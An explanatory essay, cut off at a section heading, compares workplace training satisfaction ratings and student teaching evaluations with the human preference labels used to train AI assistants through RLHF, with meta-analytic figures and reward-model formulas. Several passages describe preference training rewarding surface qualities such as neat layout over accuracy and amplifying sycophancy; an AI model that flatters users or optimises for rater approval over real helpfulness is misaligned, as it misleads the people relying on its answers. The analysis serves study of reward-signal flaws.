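# What trainee satisfaction ratings reveal about human preference labels as reward signals

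## How trainees rate courses and how raters train AI models

Organizations that train their employees usually ask them afterwards what they thought of the course. Researchers have compared those ratings with what the same employees learned and later did at work, and found that they match poorly. People can enjoy a course that taught them little. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect similar judgments. They show a person two answers to the same question, record which one the person prefers, and train the assistant to give more answers of the preferred kind. The findings on course ratings raise the question of how well these preferences show which answers help people.

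### One course, four levels

The usual vocabulary for judging a course comes from Donald Kirkpatrick, who taught supervisors at the University of Wisconsin in the 1950s and decided to evaluate his own program while working on a doctorate. By his account in the *ASTD Handbook of Measuring and Evaluating Training*, he began by asking how participants reacted and whether they learned. *Techniques for Evaluating Training Programs* (Kirkpatrick, 1960) later listed four concerns, reaction, learning, behavior and results, which trainers now call levels.

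Suppose a factory sends twenty machine operators on a one-day course in how to cut the power before clearing a jam, and they rate the course on a form at the end of the day. Their ratings measure what Kirkpatrick called reaction. He defined it as how well trainees liked the program, and stressed that it doesn't include any measurement of learning. The operators might rate the course highly because the instructor was funny and let them go early.

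To measure learning, the instructor takes each operator to a practice machine and asks them to run the whole shutdown sequence. Eighteen get it right, which shows they can do it in a training room with someone watching.

Behavior is what trainees do on the job. An operator who passed the test may still reach into a jammed machine with the power on when the shift is behind its quota. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) renamed this level transfer, to stress that it concerns use on the job. Guides disagree about when to measure it. EBSCO's overview of the model recommends examining participants three to six months after training begins, while Kirkpatrick Partners, the firm that now runs the model, warns that anyone who waits 90 days to start may miss the chance to correct the course.

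Results are the effects on the organization, here injuries and lost hours over the following year. They matter most to the factory and are the hardest to interpret. Serious injuries are rare enough in one plant that a year with few of them may be due to chance, and the owner may have installed new machine guards the same spring, which could also have reduced injuries.

Most organizations measure reaction because a one-page form is enough to do it. Alliger and colleagues reported mid-1990s figures from the American Society for Training and Development, now the Association for Talent Development (ATD). Over 90 percent of courses had a reaction measure, about a third had a measure of learning, about a tenth had a measure of behavior, and almost none had a measure of results. Surveys that count organizations instead of courses produce higher figures, since an organization counts even if it tests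 trainees in only one course out of fifty. In ATD's *The Future of Evaluating Learning and Measuring Impact* (2025), a survey of 277 mostly American training professionals, 93 percent said their organization collected satisfaction data on at least some programs, 70 percent said the same of learning and 42 percent of behavior. ATD's *L&D's Struggle With Learning Evaluation* (2019) summarizes an earlier survey of 779 professionals, in which the figure for results was 38 percent. Among the 2025 respondents whose organizations evaluated their courses, 54 percent named the difficulty of isolating training's effect as a major challenge, and 51 percent named a lack of staff and time.

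Training directors also have a commercial reason to collect reactions, even if they doubt that reactions measure learning. Kirkpatrick remembered wanting participants to go back to their companies with good things to say, "because they are our customers." In the 1960 article he warned that management might cancel a program because one superintendent had told the plant manager it was "for the birds." He also thought people had to like a course to get the most from it.

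Kirkpatrick had doubts about trainee ratings. His colleagues at Wisconsin noticed that some discussion leaders got very high ratings because of their personality, while less dynamic leaders got low ratings for material that the staff often thought more practical. They began having a coordinator rate every leader too. The coordinator's ratings were usually close to the group's but sometimes differed considerably. This is weak evidence, because the coordinator's ratings were also opinions formed during the session, and nobody checked either set of ratings against what participants later did.

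Kirkpatrick Partners sells certification in the Kirkpatrick model and an AI tool for designing courses with it. According to the firm's *The Kirkpatrick Model*, Vanessa Milara Alzate expanded the model in 2026 to include the "performance environment", meaning the conditions at work that help or hinder people in applying what they learned, and extended its use beyond training. In *The New Kirkpatrick Model*, the firm gives the example of a safety program that builds awareness while production quotas discourage compliance.

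The firm's current definition of reaction is also wider than Kirkpatrick's, covering whether people find a program relevant as well as whether they enjoy it. Alliger and colleagues had already made a similar distinction in 1998, between affective reactions, which report how much trainees liked the training, and utility judgments, which report how useful they expect it to be. The firm considers relevance the better sign that people will use what they learned, but cites no study for this. It also states that reaction alone cannot show whether transfer will occur. The firm has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells help with all four levels, but independent research supports it.

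### What a correlation measures

Trainers would still like to skip the expensive levels. Alliger and colleagues noted an interest in working out from reactions alone whether a course "works". Whether anyone can do that depends largely on the correlation between reactions and the other measures:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

The correlation coefficient $r$ is the covariance of two measures, such as liking and test scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely the two rise and fall together along a straight line. At $r = 0.3$, trainees who liked the course one standard deviation more than average would score, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, here 9 percent.

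Even if the correlation between satisfaction and learning is zero, everyone may have learned a great deal, as long as those who liked the course learned no more than those who did not. The correlation among trainees in one course may also differ from the correlation among courses, which is the one someone needs when choosing between two courses. And there can be no correlation unless both measures vary. Kirkpatrick reprinted a tally of 29 forms from employees whom the meat company Oscar Mayer had sent to Wisconsin's management programs, and all 29 had a tick beside "very well organized and helpful."

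### From a preference to a trained model

A company building an AI assistant first trains a language model to continue text from a vast collection of documents. The resulting model can write, but it needs a second phase of training, called post-training, to behave like an assistant. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training an AI model on human feedback starts with preference labels. A rater, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two or more responses and marks the better one, following detailed instructions from the company. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternatives, even if all the responses are wrong. Some early projects let raters express the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but reduced the answer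 to a simple choice before training.

Raters cannot read everything the assistant will write during training, so the company trains another model to predict their choices. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Lambert gives the standard recipe, which rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

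$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, since adding ten points to every response's score would not change the predictions. Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A to B, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. If raters prefer A 60 percent of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln(1.5)$, or about 0.41.

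That gap depends on how consistently raters choose A, not on how much the choice matters. Suppose B contains a factual error that one rater in five notices. Those raters always choose A and the others choose effectively at random, so A is chosen 60% of the time and the gap is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. Now suppose two other responses are equally accurate, and nineteen raters in twenty slightly prefer the one with the neater layout. The gap is then $\ln(19)$, about 2.94, so the reward difference for layout is roughly seven times the difference for accuracy.

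In the last stage the assistant itself learns from these scores. Researchers call it the policy, by which they mean a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective, in slightly different notation, as

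$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the model it started from. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its size depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

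A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller and so increases optimization pressure. Many other papers multiply the KL term by $\beta$ itself, so in those papers a larger $\beta$ means less pressure.

The objective has an exact solution, though practical algorithms only approximate it. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta R}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the starting model writes only A and B, equally often, and A has the 0.41 advantage from above, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy writes A 60 percent of the time, as often as raters preferred it. Without any new labels, that share rises to 88 percent with $\beta = 5$ and about 98 percent with $\beta = 10$. A company can also apply pressure without further training by drawing several responses from the model and showing the user the one with the highest score, and the pressure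 increases with the number of responses drawn.

A training director who reads course forms can discount the ones that praise the instructor's jokes, but the algorithm in RLHF receives only the score, so it cannot make that adjustment.

### Where human labels still count

Developers now use other methods alongside RLHF in post-training. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, companies can reward correctness directly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses this approach alongside human feedback and a newer option, the rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge grades each criterion separately, and a formula combines the grades into a reward. Even when answers can be checked, developers have to decide whether to reward qualities like style and length as well, and by how much.

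An AI model can also do the rater's job. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how developers have a language model produce preference data using a written set of principles, a "constitution", and then train a preference model on that data. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the AI judge receives the full constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, along with several numbered responses. It explains in two or three sentences which response best fits the principles and ends with that response's number. Such a judge has no more information than a paid rater about what happened to the person who took the advice.

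Companies do not publish how much of the work people still do, but their 2026 documents show that people remain involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that post-training aims at the values in the constitution and, separately, that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection" and other tasks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, and material from vendors and experienced professionals. It does not list ratings separately, so it gives little information about preference labels.

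Researchers are more definite about the role of human feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study largely by Anthropic staff, write that it still plays "a central role in post-training", alongside synthetic data from constitutions and similar documents. They add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and criticizes them for disclosing little. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls preferences and rubrics the two dominant forms of feedback when nobody can verify the answer, and cites work in which training on rubrics did better at instruction-following. Lambert considers the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and nothing in the companies' documents contradicts that.

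The comparison with training courses applies to part of what an assistant learns, but much less to its skill in mathematics. In *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. In such cases, it is also hard to find out later whether the approved answer helped anyone.

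Ordinary users also judge responses, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two responses. Some companies train on these clicks, while others only use them to compare models. OpenAI has blamed one bad update partly on giving such short-term signals too much weight. All of these people, like university students who rate their teachers near the end of a term, answer before they can see the consequences, though trainees return to their jobs and may find out later. Paid raters often have no use for the responses they judge, and Lambert lists as an open question whether their labels carry over to the people who use the product.

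| Who answers | What they rate | When | What they cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | A course and its instructor, sometimes its expected usefulness | Usually as the course ends | Whether they will remember the material, and whether the job will let them use it |
| Student | A teacher and a course | Usually near the end of term | How well the course has prepared them for later ones |
| Paid rater | Two or more responses to the same prompt | Soon after reading them | Whether the preferred response would have worked for someone who relied on it |
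| User | A response to their own request, or a choice between two | Usually soon after reading it | What will follow if they act on it, and whether an error they missed will matter |

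## How well liking a course predicts learning and job performance

Alliger and Janak (1989), in *Kirkpatrick's Levels of Training Criteria*, identified three assumptions people make about Kirkpatrick's four levels: that each level gives more information than the one before it, that each causes the next, and that all four correlate positively. If the second assumption held, liking a course would lead people to learn more from it, and learning more would lead them to do their jobs better. Alliger and Janak searched thirty years of research for published correlations between the levels and found 12 usable studies with 26 correlations, most of them modest. They also warned that the model's convenient vocabulary led people to overgeneralize.

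### Thirty-four studies

In the 1990s Alliger and colleagues repeated the search more broadly. They went through journals by hand, searched databases and dissertations, and asked other researchers for unpublished work. They counted 34 studies and 111 correlations in their Air Force report, and 115 correlations in the 1997 journal version. The trainees included life insurance agents, soldiers in boot camp and people learning to use office software. The team still considered this a small number of studies. Many others had measured both reactions and learning but had not reported the correlation between them.

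The team sorted reactions into affective reactions, utility judgments, and a third category for forms that blended both kinds of question into one score. They divided measures of learning into tests at the end of the course, tests some time later, and demonstrations of skill such as role plays and simulations. Then they averaged the correlations, giving more weight to studies with more trainees. The number of correlations behind each average is in brackets.

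| Measure | Test at end of course | Skill shown in training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective reactions | .02 (11) | .03 (9) | .07 (6) |
| Utility judgments | .26 (6) | .03 (3) | .18 (3) |
| Forms mixing the two | .14 (6) | .12 (8) | .21 (9) |
| All reactions together | .08 (23) | .05 (20) | .13 (18) |
| Test at end of course | | .18 (13) | .11 (16) |
| Later test | .35 (2) | .14 (2) | .08 (4) |
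| Skill shown in training | .18 (13) | | .18 (7) |

One way to get a feel for these numbers is to pick two trainees at random and ask how often the one with the higher rating also has the higher test score. If both measures follow a bell curve, the answer depends only on the correlation:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At $r = .02$, the trainee in a pair who liked the course more also scored higher on the end-of-course test about 50.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. For liking and transfer, the figure is about 52 percent. Utility judgments predict both outcomes better, at about 58 percent for the test and 56 percent for transfer.

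Alliger and colleagues concluded that liking a course is unrelated to learning from it or using it, and that evaluators who want to predict whether trainees will use what they learned (transfer) should ask how useful the course was. The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger than for the second. The estimated relationship between usefulness ratings and end-of-course test scores is based on six correlations, and the one between usefulness ratings and transfer is based on three. Based on another three, the correlation between usefulness ratings and demonstrated skill was .03, no higher than for liking. If trainees could tell how useful a course was partly because they knew how much they had learned, we would expect their ratings to correlate at least somewhat with demonstrated skill.

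Oddly, the forms that mixed both kinds of question did better than their components would suggest. Affective reactions and utility judgments correlated .34 on average, in only three studies. Given that figure, an equal blend of the two should correlate about .15 with transfer and about .04 with demonstrated skill, but the mixed forms reached .21 and .12. The rows of the table come from different studies, with different courses, trainees and job measures, and those differences probably account for some of the gap between liking and usefulness as well.

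### Tests at the end of a course

The same table gives organizations that want to predict transfer a reason to consider trainees' opinions as well as test scores. Utility judgments correlated .18 with performance on the job, the same as demonstrated skill, while end-of-course test scores correlated .11 and later tests .08. Alliger and colleagues had expected utility judgments to predict transfer better than liking did, but were surprised that they also predicted it better than tests of knowledge. They suggested that trainees who judge a course's usefulness already take into account the conditions they will face at work.

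Someone who shows a skill on a test may have no chance to use it at work. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, note that researchers have had little success showing that people who learn more in training change their behavior more afterward. The paper attributes much of this to the work environment. For example, an employee who has mastered a new spreadsheet program will not use it if the office still runs the old one.

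Training can be effective even when trainees' satisfaction with a course correlates only weakly with their learning and job performance. Arthur and colleagues pooled 162 sources to estimate the effect of training, mostly by comparing trained people with untrained ones. The average effect was 0.63 standard deviations on measures of learning and 0.62 on measures of job behavior. An effect of 0.62 would put the average trained employee ahead of roughly 73 percent of untrained employees.

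In a 1982 study by Ronald Clement, new supervisors in state government took a course in managing, communicating and training others, and gave it an average rating of 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Tests before and after the course showed significant gains in all three skills, but the trainees' ratings correlated significantly with their learning only for communicating.

Tests also show more directly than ratings whether trainees have learned a skill. An organization can watch its machine operators carry out a shutdown sequence to see whether they can do it, while how much they enjoyed the course is almost no evidence either way. Predicting what the operators will do at work is harder, and neither tests nor ratings do it well. Correlations with results, the fourth level, are higher, at .52 for end-of-course tests and .48 for job performance, but the first comes from two studies and the second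 from one, which is too few to rely on.

### Later meta-analyses

Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions*, examined what trainee reactions measure. The strongest predictor was the instructor's style, with a correlation of .66, followed by the amount of human interaction in the course, at .56. Trainees' own characteristics, such as anxiety and motivation before the course, were weaker predictors. What trainees thought of the course's features was also more strongly related to their ratings than to how much they learned. The ratings therefore carry information mostly about how the course felt to attend. Some of the .66 correlation may come from trainees judging the instructor and the course in the same sitting, when a good mood can raise both ratings.

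People who rated a course more highly also tended to gain more motivation (a standardized coefficient of .51) and more self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their own ability (.24). An organization may want both, but neither is evidence that the trainee can do the job.

The 2008 meta-analysis by Sitzmann and colleagues found no difference between affective reactions and utility judgments in how they related to learning outcomes, which weakens the earlier finding that utility judgments predict learning better. Aguinis and Kraiger (2009), in *Benefits of Training and Development for Individuals and Teams, Organizations, and Society*, still repeated the claim that utility judgments are more closely related to learning. They had good reason to treat the two as separate attitudes, since a study of 9,128 government employees had found that answers on reaction forms fell into the same two groups.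 But separate attitudes can predict learning equally poorly. The gap between .02 and .26 in the older table depends on only six correlations for utility judgments, and the later result is a good reason not to rely on it.

*Trainee Reactions* (2022), a research summary from QIC-WD, an American center that works on the child welfare workforce, cites the 2008 meta-analysis as finding that reactions have a modest relationship with knowledge right after training and none with knowledge measured later. For transfer, it cites *Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010), a review of 89 studies, as finding that utility judgments have a modest relationship with transfer and affective reactions have none. This matches the 1997 pattern for transfer. *Revisiting trainee reactions* cites the same review as finding that overall reactions do not relate to transfer. The two findings are compatible,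 because averaging in the affective questions would dilute whatever the utility questions predict.

Individual studies give less consistent results. *Revisiting trainee reactions* lists some that found no effect of reactions on learning or transfer, one from 2012 that found a positive relationship with both, and one from 2003 that found a negative relationship. The studies disagree partly because researchers count different things as learning. In a 1985 study of a course for supervisors, ratings correlated with learning, but the ratings were trainees' own impressions of how much they had learned. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-assessment of knowledge*, found that such impressions correlate most strongly with motivation and satisfaction. A study that lets trainees grade their own learning is therefore likely to find that satisfied trainees learned more, whether or not they did.

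Trainers often hear a simpler version of these findings. ATD's *Performance-Focused Smile Sheets*, a post that promotes a redesigned feedback form, puts the correlation at about .09 and calls it "basically no correlation at all." That is fair for questions about liking but too sweeping for questions about usefulness, which do seem to predict transfer slightly.

### Five Air Force courses

*Reaction and Learning as Predictors of Job Performance* (Boyd, 1999) used records from five technical courses for new US Air Force recruits. Before graduating, each trainee answered 20 questions about the training on a five-point scale. Boyd compared each trainee's average answer with their average written test score and with the overall rating their supervisor later gave them on the job. The Air Force usually surveys supervisors 6 to 12 months after a graduate starts work and requires them to reply, so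 few ratings are missing.

| Course | Trainees | Reaction and test | Reaction and supervisor's rating | Test and supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft life support | 34 | −.18 | .01 | .00 |
| Turboprop mechanic | 60 | .08 | −.13 | −.01 |
| Aircraft fuel systems | 64 | .25 | −.16 | .21 |
| Pneudraulic systems | 18 | −.26 | .03 | .13 |
| Aircraft armament | 12 | .12 | .39 | .32 |

None of the 15 correlations was significant at the .01 level Boyd had set. The .39 correlation in the armament course stands out, but it comes from twelve people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .79. When each course is weighted by its number of trainees, the average correlation is .06 between reactions and tests, −.07 between reactions and supervisors' ratings, and .10 between tests and supervisors' ratings. The last is almost the same as the .11 in the meta-analysis.

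Boyd also looked at answers to a single question, whether the tests had fairly measured what the trainee knew. In two courses, trainees with higher scores were more likely to say yes, with correlations of .34 and .38. Their answers did not predict what their supervisors thought of them. Boyd took this as a sign that recruits can't assess their own knowledge, though it may only mean that people consider a test fair when they do well on it.

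### Could poor measurement hide a stronger link?

Random error pulls correlations toward zero. A trainee who is tired or in a hurry ticks boxes carelessly, and a supervisor may rate an employee on the strength of one bad week. Researchers can correct for this if they know each measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that isn't random error. Alliger and colleagues report average reliabilities of .82 for affective reactions and .86 for transfer. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of their product:

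$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{.07}{\sqrt{.82 \times .86}} \approx .08$$

So random error explains very little. The same correction raises the correlation with transfer from .18 to .21 for utility judgments and from .11 to .14 for end-of-course tests. Random error alone could reduce a true correlation of .30 to .07 only if both measures had reliabilities of about .23.

The .86 reliability for job performance may be too high. Some methods of calculating reliability produce a high figure when one supervisor gives similar answers to ten questions about an employee, even if a second supervisor would have answered quite differently. But even if the true reliability of the job measures were only .50, the corrected correlation between liking and transfer would still be about .11.

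A more serious worry is that Boyd's data had little variation to correlate. The five courses had average ratings between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5, and the standard deviation within each course was between .29 and .40. Test scores also varied little, with course averages between 85 and 92, and the data excluded anyone who failed to graduate.

There is a correction for this as well. If $u$ is the factor by which the spread of ratings would widen in a more varied group, the expected correlation in that group is

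$$r_{\text{wide}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

Doubling the spread of ratings would raise the correlation from .07 to .14. Reaching .30 would take a spread about 4.5 times as wide, which in Boyd's courses would mean a standard deviation of between 1.3 and 1.8 points. The maximum on a five-point scale is 2, which requires half the class to give the lowest mark and half to give the highest. A narrow range of test scores or job ratings could weaken the correlation further, so the relationship in a more varied group might be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. It might also take a different form, because the formula assumes that the same straight line continues beyond the data. For example, trainees who hated a course may have had a reason, such as an instructor who never turned up.

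The correction doesn't help a training director who has to use the forms, though. If trainees almost always tick four or five, the director has only those ratings to work with, so the uncorrected correlation is the right guide to how well they predict learning and job performance.

Mismatched content may matter more than either of these. A course might teach employees to handle hazardous materials, while their supervisor rates their overall job performance. An employee who follows the procedure perfectly could still get a poor rating for being late. Alliger and colleagues judged how closely each measure matched the content of the training. The average correlation was .16 (from 45 correlations) when both measures matched it closely and .04 (from 42) when only one did. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the measures that didn't match closely were reactions, so the comparison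 partly repeats the finding that reactions correlate weakly with other measures. Even a correlation of .16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation.

None of these corrections fixes another weakness of end-of-course tests, which is that they also measure what people already knew when they arrived. An experienced mechanic can be bored by a three-day course and still get full marks, while a beginner can enjoy it, learn a lot and score lower. It would be fairer to compare ratings with gains in test scores than with final scores. Clement had tests from before and after his course, and the ratings still tracked learning in only one of the three skills.

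Finally, an average near zero could hide strong relationships that cancel out. Sitzmann and colleagues found that reactions correlated more strongly with outcomes in courses that used technology heavily. Boyd describes a 1992 study in which reactions were more closely related to learning once the researchers took trainees' motivation into account. In some courses, the relationship may be negative. Alliger and Janak wondered whether people learn only when they are "challenged to the point of experiencing the training as somewhat unpleasant." These possibilities deserve more research, but they offer little help to someone interpreting the forms, who would need to know in advance what kind of course and trainee they came from.

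### Comparing trainees and comparing courses

Most of the correlations so far compare people who took the same course, so a training director can't use them to tell which of two courses teaches more. If Ana rates every course highly and Ben rates none highly, their habits weaken the correlation among trainees but don't make the course averages less informative.

The covariance, which is the top half of the formula for a correlation, splits neatly into a part within courses and a part between them:

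$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid \text{course})\big]}_{\text{within courses}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar{X}_{\text{course}}, \bar{Y}_{\text{course}}\big)}_{\text{between courses}}$$

When Boyd pooled all 188 graduates, reactions correlated −.02 with supervisors' ratings. Boyd's figures also make it possible to calculate the relationships within and between courses separately. The covariance was about −.022 within courses and about +.015 between them, so the two partly cancelled out when pooled. Only about 7 percent of the variation in trainees' ratings lay between courses, so a pooled correlation is of little use for judging which course was better.

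Across the five course averages, the correlation between reactions and supervisors' ratings is .61. The turboprop course had the lowest average on both measures, and the armament course had the highest. This is weak evidence, because with only five courses the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.59 to .97, and supervisors of turboprop mechanics may be stricter than supervisors of armament crews. Test scores can't settle the question, because each course had its own tests. Still, the figure shows that a near-zero correlation among trainees is little evidence about whether reactions can help in choosing between courses.

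Some evidence suggests that popular courses can differ considerably in what they achieve. Aguinis and Kraiger describe a 2006 review of 28 studies of crew resource management training, which teaches aircrews and medical teams to communicate and share decisions. Trainees generally reacted well to it, but the results for learning and behavior on the job were mixed, and were better in aviation than in health care. In one study, trainees communicated often and kept track of the situation, but had trouble diagnosing the medical problem, and nobody took the lead or delegated tasks. If trainees like nearly all courses of one type, their approval can't help anyone choose among them. But the review did not test whether the better-liked courses were also more effective.

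The distinction also matters for AI training, because a preference label compares two responses to the same prompt rather than two raters. A better test of whether ratings can identify good teaching would use many instructors who teach the same material and whose students take the same exam. Universities often meet these conditions, but companies rarely do.

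## Whether highly rated teachers produce more learning

Large universities can test whether highly rated teachers produce more learning because they often teach the same course to many classes at once. The answer matters in practice because nearly all colleges and universities in North America ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. If students of highly rated teachers learn no more than other students, these colleges are rewarding something other than teaching.

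### How a multisection study works

Suppose a university teaches introductory statistics to 600 students in twenty sections of thirty, each with its own teacher but the same syllabus. In the last weeks of term the students rate their teachers, and then they all take the same final exam. A researcher calculates the average rating and average exam score for each section, then correlates the two across the twenty sections. A positive correlation means that sections with higher ratings also tended to have higher exam scores.

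This correlation compares teachers, unlike most of those for workplace trainees, so it is evidence about whether a different instructor would have taught the same students better. Personal rating habits also matter less, because one student who gives everybody full marks barely changes an average of thirty ratings.

A drawback of the design is that the 600 students yield only twenty data points. A university with eight sections yields eight, no matter how many students are in each section.

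Comparing sections also works properly only if they start out equal, and students usually choose their own section. If the keenest students hear about a popular teacher and enroll early, that section will have high ratings and high scores even if the teacher adds nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by predicting each student's exam result from earlier grades or test scores, then comparing how far each section scored above or below its prediction. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found 97 multisection studies, only 34 of which adjusted for students' ability or prior knowledge.

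### How the estimate shrank

Cohen (1981), in *Student ratings of instruction and student achievement*, found an average correlation of .43 between instructor ratings and student achievement across 68 multisection studies. By the pairwise formula in the previous section, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the better-scoring section about 64 percent of the time. Cohen concluded that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers", and hundreds of later publications cited the article. Feldman (1989) reviewed much the same studies and reported correlations as high as .57 for particular qualities, such as how well the teacher prepared and organized the course.

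Both meta-analyses gave every study equal weight, although more than a third of the studies in Cohen's had ten or fewer sections. *Student evaluations of teaching* (Clayson, 2009) averaged 42 studies in two ways. The correlation was .33 with equal weights and .13 when studies with more sections counted for more. Uttl and colleagues reject the .13 because Clayson entered what remained of Cohen's meta-analysis as if it were a single study with 35 sections. But small studies had in fact reported much higher correlations than large ones, as the drop suggested.

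Small studies can mislead even when each researcher has done the arithmetic correctly. By convention, a correlation counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that far from zero less than 5 percent of the time. For a study with $k$ sections, the smallest correlation that qualifies is

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + k - 2}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. With 8 sections the correlation must exceed about .71, and with 30 sections about .36. With 190 sections, the size of the largest study, .14 is enough.

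If ratings and learning were unrelated, one in forty studies of eight sections would still find a correlation above .71 by chance. A researcher who found it would have a striking result to publish, while those who found .10 or −.20 might never write theirs up. Averaging the published studies would then produce a sizable correlation even though ratings and learning were unrelated.

Of the 97 studies that Uttl and colleagues compiled, eight had only five sections and eight had more than fifty.

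| Five-section studies | Correlation | Largest studies (sections) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | .92 | Microeconomics (190) | .04 |
| Psychology | .89 | Macroeconomics (119) | −.26 |
| Mathematics | .80 | Intermediate microeconomics (85) | −.09 |
| Calculus | .74 | Core courses (82) | .21 |
| Calculus | .60 | Mathematics (75) | .29 |
| Finance | .29 | Macroeconomics (63) | −.25 |
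| Trigonometry | −.15 | Microeconomics (58) | .15 |
| Psychology | −.80 | Chemistry (53) | .28 |

The simple average correlation is .41 for the five-section studies and .05 for the largest ones. Correlations around .90 are also implausible on their own, because neither rating forms nor exams are precise enough to correlate that strongly with anything.

To correct for this, Uttl's team used several methods. One fits a curve to the correlation against study size and extrapolates to an infinitely large study. The team applied this method to the earlier collections as well as their own.

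| Collection | Average before correction | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, overall instructor rating | .43 | .27 | .10 to .42 |
| Feldman, preparation and organization | .57 | .05 | −.21 to .31 |
| Clayson, equal weights | .33 | .06 | −.06 to .17 |
| Uttl and colleagues, all 97 studies | .23 | .12 | .03 to .21 |
| Uttl and colleagues, 34 studies with ability adjustments | .16 | −.06 | −.17 to .07 |

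Uttl and colleagues' conclusion that ratings and learning are unrelated rests on the last row and is a little stronger than the evidence allows. The correlation for all 97 studies is small but distinguishable from zero. The −.06 depends on extrapolating from 34 studies, and a simpler method, which keeps only the ability-adjusted studies with at least 30 sections, gives .08. Removing two small studies with correlations of −.94 and −.75 raises the uncorrected average from .16 to .20 but hardly changes the corrected figure.

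Publication bias may not account for the whole pattern either. Most of the correlations in Cohen's collection were not significant, so journals can't have been filtering strictly for significance. The studies' results also vary more than chance would produce, so students may recognize good teaching in some courses and not in others. Still, none of this evidence supports a correlation near .43. If the correlation is .12, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the better-scoring section about 54 percent of the time.

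### Conflicts of interest and the defenders' case

These studies found higher correlations between ratings and learning, on average, when a researcher had a known conflict of interest. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching* (Uttl et al., 2019) checked whether the researchers behind all 97 studies had worked for a company that sold rating systems, worked in a unit that evaluated teaching, or held an administrative post such as dean. Few of the articles had disclosed any of this. The average correlation was .57 in the 15 studies with a commercial tie, .33 where an author was an administrator, .25 where an author worked in an evaluation unit, and .06 in the 43 studies with no known conflict.

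The comparison doesn't fully support the paper's title. All 15 studies with commercial ties appeared before 1981, and nine of them had eight sections or fewer. Studies from before 1981 averaged .31 and later ones .06, so the effects of commercial ties, age and small size are hard to separate. The coding also treated ordinary professors as free of conflicts, though universities' continued use of ratings could affect their careers.

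Herbert Marsh, who developed a widely used rating form and founded a company to sell it, has been one of the main defenders of student ratings. In a 2007 review, Marsh argued that multisection studies provided perhaps the strongest support for the validity of ratings of any area of research on them. Abrami and d'Apollonia (1999) put the correlation between ratings and learning at .47 after correcting for imperfect measurement. Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2012) combined the earlier meta-analyses and also concluded that ratings are valid.

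None of these reviews solves the problem of small studies. Correcting for imperfect measurement increases a correlation even if it was already too high. Combining meta-analyses doesn't help if some of them gave a study of five sections the same weight as one of 75.

The defenders have some better evidence. One of Marsh's own studies, with 31 sections and an adjustment for ability, found a significant correlation of .38. A 1978 study of 75 mathematics sections, whose author had no known conflict of interest, found .29 after a similar adjustment. Cohen's collection still yields .27 after the correction for small studies. The large economics studies are evidence against the defenders, and two of them found correlations that were clearly negative or close to it. I don't expect either side's best examples to settle the matter, because the common exam is an imperfect measure of what a teacher achieved.

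### What happens in the next course

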